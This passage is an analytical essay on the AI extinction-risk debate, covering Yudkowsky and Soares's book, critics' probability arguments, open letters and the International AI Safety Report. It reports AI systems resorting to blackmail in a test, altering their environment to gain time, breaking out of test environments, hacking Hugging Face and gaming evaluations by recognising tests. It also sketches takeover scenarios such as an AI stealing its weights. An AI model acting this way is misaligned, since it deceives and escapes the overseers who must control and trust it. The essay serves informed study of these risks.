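Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar from AI. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, quotes an example from the book's online supplement in which people train an AI to paint a barn red. The AI may end up caring about red barns, or it may end up liking smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from its owner. Any of these would produce a red barn during training, so the owner can't tell from the barn which one the AI has. The difference shows only when the AI becomes capable enough to get bright colours or approving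 looks in some other way.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however people train it. The barn example supports the weaker conclusion that the trainers won't know what they have got. To establish that disaster is nearly certain, Yudkowsky and Soares also have to show that almost all the possible results are fatal.

### Why almost any goal would leave no room for people

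Soares told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that "happy, healthy, flourishing people are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem." The sympathetic *Book Review* considers ways people might still survive and gives an objection to each. A superintelligence could build machines more useful than people. Rather than trade with people, it could make better use of their land and materials itself. If it left them alone, they might set off nuclear weapons or build a rival superintelligence. It could also design pets that suited it better than people. Yudkowsky and Soares add that people keep dogs rather than wolves, so humans kept as pets might change as much as wolves did in becoming dogs.

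None of this requires the AI to hate anybody. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport quotes Yudkowsky's comparison with builders who put a skyscraper on top of an ant heap without trying to kill the ants.

One objection is that even a slight concern for people might save them, because sparing one planet would take very little of a superintelligence's resources. *The title is reasonable* answers that an AI trying to expand into space as fast as possible would lose many galaxies' worth of resources by holding back on Earth, so it would have to be quite nice, not just slightly nice, to do so. Raemon still allowed a chance of up to about 9 per cent that niceness would make a relevant difference, and a chance that high rules out 99 per cent certainty that everyone would die.

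Yudkowsky and Soares think people would certainly lose a conflict with a superintelligence. They compare it to cavalry from 1825 facing a modern army. Computer chips switch much faster than brain cells fire, and an AI could copy itself in minutes. Three chapters tell the story of Sable, a fictional AI that steals its own weights, starts a pandemic and later covers the Earth with power plants. The story is meant to show just one way people could lose. Quirk worried that readers would find flaws in the story and think they had refuted the book.

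### One attempt

People usually make a technology safe by letting it fail and then fixing it. Yudkowsky and Soares think this won't work for superintelligence because of a gap between "before", when the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from correcting it, and "after", when it could do both. Engineers can test their methods only before the gap, and the methods must then work after it on the first attempt.

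*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares aligning a superintelligence with three kinds of difficult engineering. A space probe can fail in conditions its makers couldn't reproduce on the ground, and nobody can retrieve it. In a nuclear reactor, a chain reaction can accelerate faster than the operators can respond. In computer security, an intelligent opponent looks for a case the defenders missed, and with a superintelligence, that opponent could be the system itself.

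### Why uncertain details don't lower their confidence

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they don't know when superintelligence will come, what it will want or how it would attack. They call these "hard calls" and the outcome an "easy call", and explain the difference with an ice cube. Anyone who drops an ice cube into hot water can predict that it will melt, even though they can't predict where each molecule will be ten minutes later. Similarly, you can be confident that your lottery ticket will lose because nobody knows which numbers will come up.

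Unlike the book, Hinton and Bengio treat ignorance as a reason to avoid confident predictions. Part of the book's reasoning is sound. If an AI has ten independent ways to take over and each has a 30 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. Showing that one is implausible would hardly change the overall chance. But the ways may all depend on the same step. If all ten require the AI to copy itself out of the company's computers unnoticed, and guards have an even chance of preventing that, the overall chance falls to about 49 per cent.

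The same question arises about goals. Suppose that only one in a million of the sets of goals that fit an AI's training would let people survive. If training in effect picked a set at random, the AI would almost certainly be lethal, and we could predict that without knowing which goals it had. But if training made each friendly set a million times more likely than each of the others, the chances of a friendly AI would be about even. Bengio's limit on the chance of a dangerous predictor also depends on how rare such predictors are and how much training favours them. He thinks they are rare and that training won't favour them much, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the same about friendly goals.

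So the ice cube comparison depends on a point the critics dispute. Physicists know that nearly every arrangement of the molecules is a melted one, and that nothing steers the water toward the rare frozen ones. AI developers are deliberately trying to get the rare friendly result. Counting possible goals can't show how well they can do so, because that depends on training.

A reader of *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (2024) objected that the near future is usually easier to predict than the distant future. Another reader replied that people can forecast the climate in 2100 but not the weather in two months. An endpoint can be easier to predict than the events leading to it, but climate scientists base their forecasts on a tested theory and more than a century of measurements.

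### From "death with dignity" to an international ban

In the 2022 "death with dignity" post, Yudkowsky urged people to keep working on the problem even though he thought survival unattainable. He suggested measuring their success by how many times they doubled humanity's odds of survival, so that improving the odds from 1:1,000 to 1:500 counts as much as improving them from 1:2 to 1:1. This gives people a reason to keep working when the chance of success is tiny, without giving them a reason to expect success.

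In March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky explained in TIME why he hadn't signed the open letter asking for a six-month pause, which Bengio had signed. He thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies, and wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike.

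In the last chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call for a treaty under which governments would monitor most of the world's high-performance AI chips and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence. They argue that this would be much cheaper than fighting the Second World War.

The tone is still grim, but the claim has changed from a prediction, "survival is unattainable", to a conditional, "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", which leaves open whether anyone will. Somebody who fully accepts the book's thesis and sees an even chance of a lasting ban should put the overall risk from superintelligence at about 50 per cent. Harms describes MIRI's view as "conditional doom, but also conditional hope".

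### A claim about the world

Harms thinks people who call the book overconfident have misunderstood it. He writes that Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone would die, not that readers should be more than 90 per cent sure of it. He thinks a non-expert would be making a mistake to become as pessimistic as they are after reading one short introductory book. Their own confidence comes from years of looking for solutions and finding none.

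Some of that history is in the online supplement. MIRI held workshops on how to build an AI that would let people correct it, and invited mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, but nobody came up with a really good idea. Raemon thought the book should have mentioned this, since readers will wonder why the two men are so sure. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares also compare the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, and say they don't mean to express complete certainty.

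Harms is right that a claim is different from a person's confidence in it. "The bridge will collapse" is true or false however confident the speaker is. But someone deciding whether to cross also needs to know how likely a collapse is, and a title without "probably" suggests that the outcome is nearly certain. *Book Review* agrees with nearly everything else but would add that word. Yudkowsky has also expressed the confidence that critics object to. According to Kraus, he told a *New York Times* columnist that the columnist had a 99.5 per cent chance of dying because of AI.

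Commenting on Raemon's defence, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt complained instead that the book's defenders retreat to a narrow claim, that building superintelligence directly with today's methods would kill everyone. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares clearly intend a broader claim, that everyone will die on the current path unless there is a miracle or a very long pause. Greenblatt expects AI systems somewhat below superintelligence to do an enormous amount of alignment research first, so superintelligence might never be built directly with today's methods. Raemon admitted that the wording had been a bit slippery, but didn't think ordinary progress would make enough difference. Later in the discussion, Greenblatt said he had probably underestimated how hard it would be for alignment research to keep up, and expected to raise his estimate of the risk.

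### Why MIRI refuses to hedge

In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) set out to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Its staff rejected advice from several people to be more diplomatic, partly because plenty of other organisations already take that approach, and many people in them privately agree with MIRI. They also thought that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them. But their main reason was that mild language won't get governments to do something so drastic, and since legislators compromise, a bill that starts weak will end up weaker.

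MIRI also makes a more modest request, that governments build an "off-switch" by preparing the agreements, chip controls and procedures they would need to stop dangerous AI projects, without yet deciding to stop them. This should appeal to people who are unsure, since they could wait for evidence without losing the ability to act on it. In a response to *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill, a critic of the book, agreed that the option to slow down would be extremely valuable.

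Yudkowsky told Albergotti that people have "a long history of not wanting to sound alarmist", and that somebody eventually has to say what is happening and see how the world responds. He accepted that this might put some people off.

Soares made the fullest case for bluntness in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He described a dinner where he encouraged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really feared. The boldest guest suggested that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that his worries were much bigger, and that superintelligence might start to wipe everyone out in as little as three years.

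His other example was SB 1047, a California bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to write explicitly about extinction. They didn't, and the governor vetoed the bill. One of the drafters concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares thought it had been too timid, because politicians took it for ordinary regulation of a promising industry. He asked why supporters who believed that everyone was going to die would want annual reports. He admitted that the episode fitted both explanations.

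He thought better evidence came from the people he and Yudkowsky had asked to endorse the book. Of the seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly, one gave qualified praise and one had no time. But most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, and no member of Congress who praised the book privately would do so in public. Someone can endorse a book because the subject matters, without believing that extinction is nearly certain. The endorsements show that blunt language didn't deter a small group of serious people, but there was no hedged version of the book for comparison.

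Soares's advice also leaves some room for hedged warnings. By courage he means saying what you believe, and he concedes that an arrogant tone can cause a backlash. Hinton and Bengio believe that nobody knows, so if they followed his advice they would say so. Soares objects to people who put the risk at 25 per cent without adding that the world would be better off if somebody stopped everyone, themselves included. Hinton and Bengio have both moved towards saying something like that.

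MIRI's history suggests that warnings can backfire, because telling ambitious people that a technology could transform or end the world apparently made some of them want to build it. The founders of DeepMind met their first major funder at a conference MIRI organised. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start that company. Yudkowsky and Soares now look back on such effects with "ambivalence or regret".

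### Three open questions

Kraus thinks the book leaves three questions unsettled. One is how hard alignment is. Unlike evolution, AI companies have thousands of engineers who can pause the process, check how it is going and devise new tests. The companies could also use AI to speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI clever enough to solve the problem would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell good solutions from bad ones. Harms compares this to hiring an untrustworthy contractor to write a bank's software. Checking 90 per cent of the code wouldn't make your money probably safe. Kraus still finds it hard to rule out an AI that is capable enough to give useful help and safe enough not to kill anyone, and nothing in the book rules it out.

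Kraus also asks whether a misaligned superintelligence would win. Companies could guard their models' weights better, laboratories could tighten security, and cheaper AI systems could watch the powerful ones for signs of scheming. There might also be billions of other capable AI agents with reasons to oppose a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents on the human side either, so they might all cooperate against people. That reply works only if alignment is as hard as they claim, so Kraus's first two questions aren't independent.

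Kraus also asks what will happen before superintelligence exists. He found it implausible that, as in the Sable story, the company would do hardly any safety testing and intelligence agencies would blame the AI's cyberattacks on human hackers. Events in the summer of 2026 partly support him, since people did find out that AI agents had hacked Hugging Face. But companies kept developing more powerful systems afterwards, which fits Yudkowsky and Soares's remark that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks".

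He also doubts that there will be a clean break between AI that is safe to study and AI that could kill everyone. If abilities grow gradually, engineers can learn from each generation. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a story about dragons that roast their keepers once fully grown, however slowly they grew. They are right that even gradual progress must at some point produce the first AI whose failure would be fatal. But what people learned from testing the previous AI will be much more useful if this one is only slightly more capable than if it is vastly more capable.

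### The charge that nobody can test it

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book offers parables instead of evidence. The three founded Mechanize, which aims to automate work with AI, so they have a financial interest in the debate. Albergotti similarly complained that there is no way to disprove the argument, and Reason's reviewer, in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, wanted extraordinary evidence for such an extraordinary claim.

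Barnett and colleagues accept that nobody can produce a hostile superintelligence as proof, but they think a theory about how training shapes goals should predict something about the AI systems people already use. On their website, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases that they say fit a theory of "alien drives", such as a Claude model resorting to blackmail in a test, ChatGPT's flattery, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, flattery and antisemitism are all very human, and that most chatbots rarely behave like this. S.K., a LessWrong user who reprinted the essay with comments, pointed to a stranger case, GPT-4o's fascination with spirals. S.K. added that an AI with human drives could still commit genocide, as humans have.

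Yudkowsky and Soares consider a chatbot's good behaviour weak evidence about its goals, because its developers trained it to sound friendly and many different goals could produce friendly behaviour. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say the same of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Most conceivable motives for sharing cookies might not be generous, but nobody concludes that the coworker is a poisoner. This is a good objection to counting possible goals, but it is less reassuring about AI, since people know a great deal about their coworkers and very little about what goes on inside a neural network.

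They also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change only genes, which contain nothing of what a person learns in life, while gradient descent adjusts every weight directly. They think gradient descent is more like an upbringing. A child raised where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral will probably think so too. S.K. mentions extramarital sex as a subject on which such teaching often fails.

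S.K. argues that the theory is consistent with today's AI systems not plotting to kill everyone, because none of them could take over or survive without people, so they would gain nothing by it. That is reasonable, but it also means that the absence of such plots can't count against the theory. Harms is more willing to make a prediction. He expects present systems to avoid shutdown and gather power in small ways, citing an automated "AI Scientist" from the company Sakana that altered its own environment to get more time. The agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026 also fit this prediction. But Hinton and Bengio would have predicted the same, so the incidents can't show whether the risk is 95 per cent or 20.

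The critics can't test their own optimism on a superintelligence either. They infer from the improvement between GPT-1 and GPT-5 that fixing problems as they appear will keep working, while Yudkowsky and Soares infer from theory that it will stop. Barnett and colleagues point out that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models or how easily developers would get them to behave in a friendly way. But the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in a blog post with the same title as the book, wrote that he had failed to see as far ahead as Yudkowsky and Soares did and should therefore move towards their view.

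### The charge of overconfidence

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who hadn't yet finished the book, commented under Raemon's post that a probability above 98 per cent was very hard to defend for anything so complex and unknown. He thought a claim of more than 20 per cent would be highly defensible and enough to support many of the same conclusions. He worried that thoughtful readers would reject the whole message because such high confidence is so easy to attack. Hinton has the same objection to Yudkowsky's certainty.

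The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog went further and put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment from misaligned AI at 2.6 per cent. Harms sets out that calculation, in which each probability assumes that everything above it in the table has failed to prevent a catastrophe.

| What could prevent a catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
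| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 30% |
| Better alignment methods make them safe | 70% | 30% |
| People see a near miss and shut them down | 60% | 40% |
| The AI isn't able to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

Multiplying the last column gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026.

Harms objects that anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps and giving each a moderate probability. Yudkowsky named this the multiple-stage fallacy. It also works in the other direction: if you divide human survival into a hundred years and give each a 99 per cent chance, you get a 63 per cent chance of doom. People also forget to adjust later steps for what earlier ones imply. In a world where ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably harder than the blogger thought, so better methods are also less likely to work. If their chance of working drops from 70 to 30 per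 cent, and the chance of a timely shutdown also drops to 30, the result rises to 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 11 per cent, which is within Hinton's range.

Some of the disagreement also arises because the book's thesis is conditional on somebody building superintelligence with methods like today's. That condition removes the first, third and fourth rows of the table, and the blogger's own numbers then give 0.3 × 0.8 = 24 per cent. He can therefore put the overall risk at 2.6 per cent and give the book's conditional claim a probability nearly ten times as high. He is still far from Yudkowsky and Soares. To reach 95 per cent with the two remaining rows, he would have to give each a failure rate of more than 97 per cent, and their arguments about goals and conflict aren't strong enough to require that.

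He nevertheless called his own estimate insane, meaning that nobody should tolerate such a risk, and thought people were more likely to die from a misaligned superintelligence than in a car crash. Quirk thought people shouldn't build superintelligence whether the figure was 10, 50 or 90 per cent. For many precautions, the exact figure indeed doesn't matter. But the earlier threshold for a halt that secret projects would weaken was about 16 per cent, so whether the risk is 10 or 90 per cent decides whether that halt is justified.

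### How the book's website uses Hinton and Bengio

Yudkowsky and Soares cite the hedgers for support. The If Anyone Builds It website quotes Hinton's private estimate of more than 50 per cent and Bengio's 20 per cent, along with other researchers' estimates, which go as high as Dan Hendrycks's "> 80%". All of them signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, so the list leaves out people who aren't worried. Bengio's figure dates from 2023, well before he became more optimistic. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that these people share their conclusion, but argue that even a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone would be far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field. In the earlier example, 5 per cent would not quite have justified a halt, but it would have if extinction were twice as bad as assumed.

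Soares also recommends asking people who dismiss the danger what they know that the Nobel laureates and the most cited researchers don't. This is a fair reply to someone who sees no danger, but it doesn't help MIRI against someone who puts the risk at 20 per cent, because Hinton, the Nobel laureate, and Bengio, the most cited researcher, put it at about the same level.

Different things would also reassure Hinton, Bengio and MIRI. Bengio said in 2023 that he had been asking people, "Please give me arguments, convince me that we shouldn't worry". MIRI wants humanity to build superintelligence one day, but only when people know how to do it safely. Raemon suggests that the book's thesis would no longer apply if researchers could confidently predict how the next generation of AI would behave, though friendly chatbots wouldn't be enough.

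| | Hinton | Bengio | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe | 10–20%; his own view in 2024 was above 50% | About 20% in 2023; no newer figure | Above 90%, according to its research leaders |
| Conditions assumed | Usually none stated; partly depends on how much safety research people do | No new regulation, in his 2023 poll | Someone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, and governments don't step in |
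| Burden of proof | Developers should prove a frontier model safe before release | People who see nothing to worry about need very strong evidence | Anyone who wants to build superintelligence must first know how to make it safe |
| Policy asked for | Far more safety research, independent testing, approval before release, a global body to contain AI | A slowdown, treaties, shared control of advanced AI, research on safer designs | A worldwide halt by treaty, with an "off-switch" prepared in the meantime |
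| What would change their minds | Progress towards AI that cares about people | A convincing argument, or a working design that stays honest and under control | A science of AI good enough to predict what a new system will do |

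## Joint statements and the International AI Safety Report

Hinton, Bengio and MIRI's leaders give probabilities of catastrophe that differ by a factor of about five, yet in May 2023 they all signed the same one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction. They could all sign it because it gives no probability. Two other public appeals, one earlier and one later, also give none. Bengio has also chaired the International AI Safety Report, a long scientific report that describes the experts' disagreement without trying to settle it.

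### The call for a six-month pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signers called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't quickly agree to one. The letter gives no estimate of the danger, so people who thought catastrophe unlikely could sign because six months seemed a short delay, as could people who expected the worst and saw the pause as a start.

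The organisers tried to keep the request narrow. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says they weren't asking for a halt to all AI research or for companies to withdraw products already on the market.

Mila, the Montreal institute Bengio founded, announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* that he had signed. Soares signed too. Hinton, who was still at Google, did not, and he said later that if researchers in America stopped, those in China would carry on. Yudkowsky refused because he thought the letter asked for too little, but he wrote in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) that a six-month moratorium would be better than none and that he respected everyone who had signed. Friends had told him that people hearing of the danger for the first time often say that maybe nobody should build the technology.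 He found this saner than anything he had heard from the industry in 20 years, and he didn't want anyone to tell these people that six months would fix the problem.

More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, but no company paused. The Guardian (2023) reported that Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised it, had never expected it to stop the companies, which he thought were caught in a "race to the bottom". Elon Musk, one of the best-known signers, announced his own AI company that July.

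The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, pointed to other results six months later. Its press release *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) credits the letter with starting the global conversation about AI risk. It also lists a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in the US Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. These events followed the letter, but they also followed the release of ChatGPT, and the European Commission had proposed its law in 2021, so the letter may have helped, but the order of events can't show how much.

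### One sentence without a number

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signers didn't ask governments or companies for a law, a pause or any other specific action.

Hinton and Bengio are the first two names listed on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Yudkowsky and Soares are further down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, so the heads of three leading AI companies publicly agreed that their industry might contribute to human extinction. LeCun did not sign, and neither did any executive of Meta, his employer at the time, according to *Statement on AI Extinction*, the LessWrong post announcing the statement.

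The signers gave very different estimates of the risk of extinction. Among them, Scott Aaronson put it at 2 per cent, William MacAskill at 3 per cent and Yudkowsky above 90, according to a collection of estimates cited by Rethink Priorities, a research group that polled Americans about the statement.

They could agree on the sentence because "global priority" could mean either a modest safety rule or a worldwide halt. On the made-up numbers in the earlier example, Aaronson and MacAskill should support the rule and oppose the halt, while Yudkowsky should want the halt.

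One commenter on the LessWrong post explained that the organisers needed to be brief because each added claim makes it more likely that someone whose signature they want will object. Suppose an organiser approaches 1,000 people, each of whom has a 90 per cent chance of accepting any given claim, independently of the other claims. A statement with one claim would get about 900 signatures, one with five claims about 590 (0.9⁵ × 1,000), and one with ten about 349. If one of the claims would cost some of these people money, those who drop out won't be a random selection.

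Brevity also makes a signature harder to interpret. Another commenter had heard people connect the "risk of extinction" with deepfakes, autonomous weapons, engineered diseases and biased algorithms, but never with Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an AI uses up the atoms people are made of. According to a third, the security expert Bruce Schneier published something close to a retraction on his blog, saying that he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war and not on the word "extinction". If a careful reader like Schneier could sign without taking in that word, others may have done so too.

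### What Americans thought of it

Rethink Priorities showed the sentence to 2,407 American adults on 2 and 3 June 2023 and adjusted the results to match the population. It estimated that 59 per cent of Americans agreed with the sentence and 26 per cent disagreed. When asked about support instead of agreement, 58 per cent were in favour and 22 per cent against. The researchers warned that people who agree with a general statement may not support the policies needed to act on it.

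There are good reasons to take that warning seriously. In June, about 68 per cent of Americans worried "only a little bit" or less about AI's effects on their daily lives. Public worry had hardly changed since a survey in April, before Hinton left Google and before some of the most famous people in AI warned of extinction in the statement. A randomly chosen person from the June survey would be more worried than one from the April survey about 52 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference.

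The same poll also shows that we can learn little from a public p(doom). Respondents put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at a mean of 26 per cent and a median of 15 per cent, but the most common answer was around 1 per cent. In an earlier survey that offered verbal categories instead of a percentage, about two thirds had called extinction "not at all likely". Worry had barely changed between the surveys, so the different question format probably explains most of the difference.

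Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* categorizes the explanations given by the 342 people who disagreed with the statement, out of a new sample of 1,101. One answer could fall into several categories.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
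| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5% |
| The idea comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Many of those in the first group objected to comparing AI with the other risks in the statement. "It's not nuclear war bad," one person wrote. Others named climate change, and younger people were much more likely than older ones to say that something else mattered more (43 per cent against 28). The comparison made the statement sound exaggerated to some readers, though it sounded serious to the signers. A few of these people might have agreed with a sentence that simply called AI dangerous, but we can't tell how many from this survey because everyone in it read the same wording.

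The people who answered "not yet" are more of a problem for Bengio. One had written a school or college paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that 39 years later everyone was still here, while another couldn't get Siri to take dictation. They thought the weakness of current systems was reason enough not to act, whereas Bengio wants governments to start early because laws and treaties take years. The 2023 sentence doesn't mention how long preparation takes, so it gave these readers no reason to reconsider.

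The sample was small, and the researchers didn't weight it to match the population. People are also not very good at knowing why they hold an opinion. Someone who disliked the statement because of its famous signers might well have written about climate change instead.

### A prohibition until somebody shows it is safe

The next big statement, FLI's Statement on Superintelligence of 22 October 2025, was much more demanding. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would end only when there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and when the public strongly supports building it.

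Hinton and Bengio both signed the statement against building superintelligence for now. The blogger Zvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Soares also supported it. Soares would have worded it differently but didn't want to fall out with allies over small differences.

| | Hinton | Bengio | Yudkowsky | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | no | signed | no | signed |
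| Extinction statement, May 2023 | signed | signed | signed | signed |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | signed | signed | unclear | signed |

The other signers came from well outside computer science. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, and Prince Harry and Meghan. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures and called the signers the broadest group ever to back an open letter on AI safety.

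The 2025 statement differs from the 2023 pause letter mainly in what happens if researchers make no progress on the problem. After six months the pause could lapse unless somebody made a case for extending it, whereas the prohibition would stay in force until somebody made a case for ending it. The statement therefore puts the burden of proof on those who want to build, which is the strong form of the precautionary principle. The pause letter contained part of this idea, since its signers wrote that powerful systems should be developed "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive". They also asked the labs to use the pause to work out shared safety protocols with independent experts, strict enough to make systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. But they set only a minimum length for the pause, and didn't say that it had to continue until the labs had met that standard.

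A signer therefore doesn't need a high p(doom). Someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent and someone who puts it at 95 per cent can both say that the developers haven't shown superintelligence to be safe, which is true whichever estimate is right. They may still disagree later, if better evidence satisfies the first person long before the second.

The statement is vague about when that would be. "Broad scientific consensus" could mean nine researchers in ten, which would let slightly over a tenth of them keep the ban in place permanently. If it means two thirds, companies might get permission while a third of the experts still expected a disaster. In a comment published with the statement, Bengio wanted systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". Zvi, who also signed, asks only for a very low risk and doesn't believe anyone could prove a superintelligence safe. The demand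 for public support is unrelated to safety, since voters could refuse a system that every scientist trusted. One of Zvi's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met both conditions.

The signers disagreed about what kind of demand they had signed. Stuart Russell described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. A scientist who signed it wrote in Asia Times that it was an unequivocal call for a global ban. In *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*, a couple who had held back from earlier "pause AI" appeals called it a pause. Each reading is defensible. The statement is a safety requirement for a company that expects to meet its conditions soon, but it is a ban if nobody can ever meet them.

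A poll that FLI published with the statement found that 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and that 5 per cent supported the existing lack of regulation. Tegmark concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because the 95 per cent includes everyone who was unsure or wanted only light regulation. The relevant figure is the 64 per cent, which is already a majority.

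### Dean Ball's objection

The policy analyst Dean Ball called the statement counterproductive and argued that it sounds pleasant only as long as nobody describes how to enforce it. In his view, without worldwide coordination somebody will build superintelligence soon after it becomes possible, and coordination strong enough to prevent that would need a global body with practically unchecked power. He thought few people would sign a text that spelled this out.

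The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people can first establish that they share a goal and then argue about plans. Tegmark gave the example of child labour, which campaigners rightly wanted to ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that a ban on child labour is far easier to enforce. He is right, and this weakens the analogy considerably, because a country can tolerate a few illegal workshops while it improves its inspections, but on the signers' own view the world can't tolerate a single illegal superintelligence. Still, his objection is to one particular way of enforcing the prohibition. Zvi complained that Ball offered only two options, a global authority or superintelligence as fast as possible, and gave no reason to rule out others.

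Ball also said he would have kept quiet if the statement had just said that people should never build superintelligence. He objected to the condition that someone must prove it safe before development can proceed, because he didn't see how safety research could continue under such a rule. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who had assumed that the drafters included the condition as a compromise to win over people like Ball. Zvi doubts that Ball would really have stayed silent. Still, the exchange suggests that softening a demand doesn't always reduce objections, because a qualification gives readers one more thing to disagree with.

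### A report for governments

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the AI summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries present agreed to support a review of the science, and Britain asked Bengio to lead it. About 30 countries, including the United States and China, nominated experts to an advisory panel, as did the European Union and the United Nations. The report summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how well the safeguards work. It makes no policy recommendations, so a government can back it without committing to any policy.

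An interim version with 75 contributors came out in May 2024. The first full report followed in January 2025, with 96 contributors, and the second in February 2026, with more than 100. Between the two full editions, Bengio's team published shorter updates in October and November 2025 because the field was changing too fast for a yearly report. The pace had already caused a problem for the first full report, which the team finished writing in early December 2024. Before it appeared, OpenAI announced test results for a model called o3 that were much better than many experts had expected, and Bengio had to add a note about the results at the front.

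Contributors to the International AI Safety Report disagreed about how likely humans are to lose control of AI, so the editors described the range of views. According to the first full report, some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and some see it as a "modest-likelihood" risk that deserves attention because it would be so severe. Hinton, LeCun and Yudkowsky could all accept this as an accurate description of the field that includes their own views.

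The formula is accurate but not very informative. It would be true whether the 96 contributors were evenly split or almost all of them thought loss of control implausible. A minister who reads that "some" experts expect to lose control of AI can't tell whether that means a few people or half the profession. The UN climate panel's reports attach numbers to such words, so that "very likely", for example, means a probability of at least 90 per cent. But the medians in the surveys discussed earlier changed with the wording of the question, and a precise figure taken from one of them could easily have misled the minister more.

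### The evidence dilemma

The first full report also named the problem that Bengio had been writing about since 2023, calling it the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early, on thin evidence, may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may be unprepared when the danger comes, or it may be too late to do anything about it.

The second half is Bengio's own argument from his 2024 essay, and the first is his critics' argument, which he gave much less room when writing for himself. The drawback his critics describe is real. In 2023, limiting the computing power that companies use for training would have looked like a sensible precaution. By 2025, companies were also getting better results by letting finished models work on a question for longer, which a limit on training would not have restricted.

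The report mentions two kinds of policy that might make the dilemma less severe. One is to agree on measures in advance and trigger them only if particular evidence of danger appears, which leaves developers free to carry on until then. The other is to require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. A sceptic should find the first much easier to accept, because if there is no danger, the measures are never triggered and the policy imposes almost no burden.

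But a trigger works only if the warning comes early enough. A company might promise to strengthen its security once a model can complete half of a set of hacking tasks. If its current model completes 20 per cent and the next completes 55, the company gets its warning at about the right time. If the next completes 95 per cent instead, the model is already far past the threshold when the company gets the warning, and safeguards that take a year to build would not be ready for another year.

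It also works only if the tests measure what they are supposed to. The second full report found that models had begun more often to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test can keep the trigger from going off. This makes the dilemma worse, because a government that waits for evidence can no longer safely assume that the evidence will come.

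### How the wording changed

The contributors' descriptions of loss of control became gradually more concrete.

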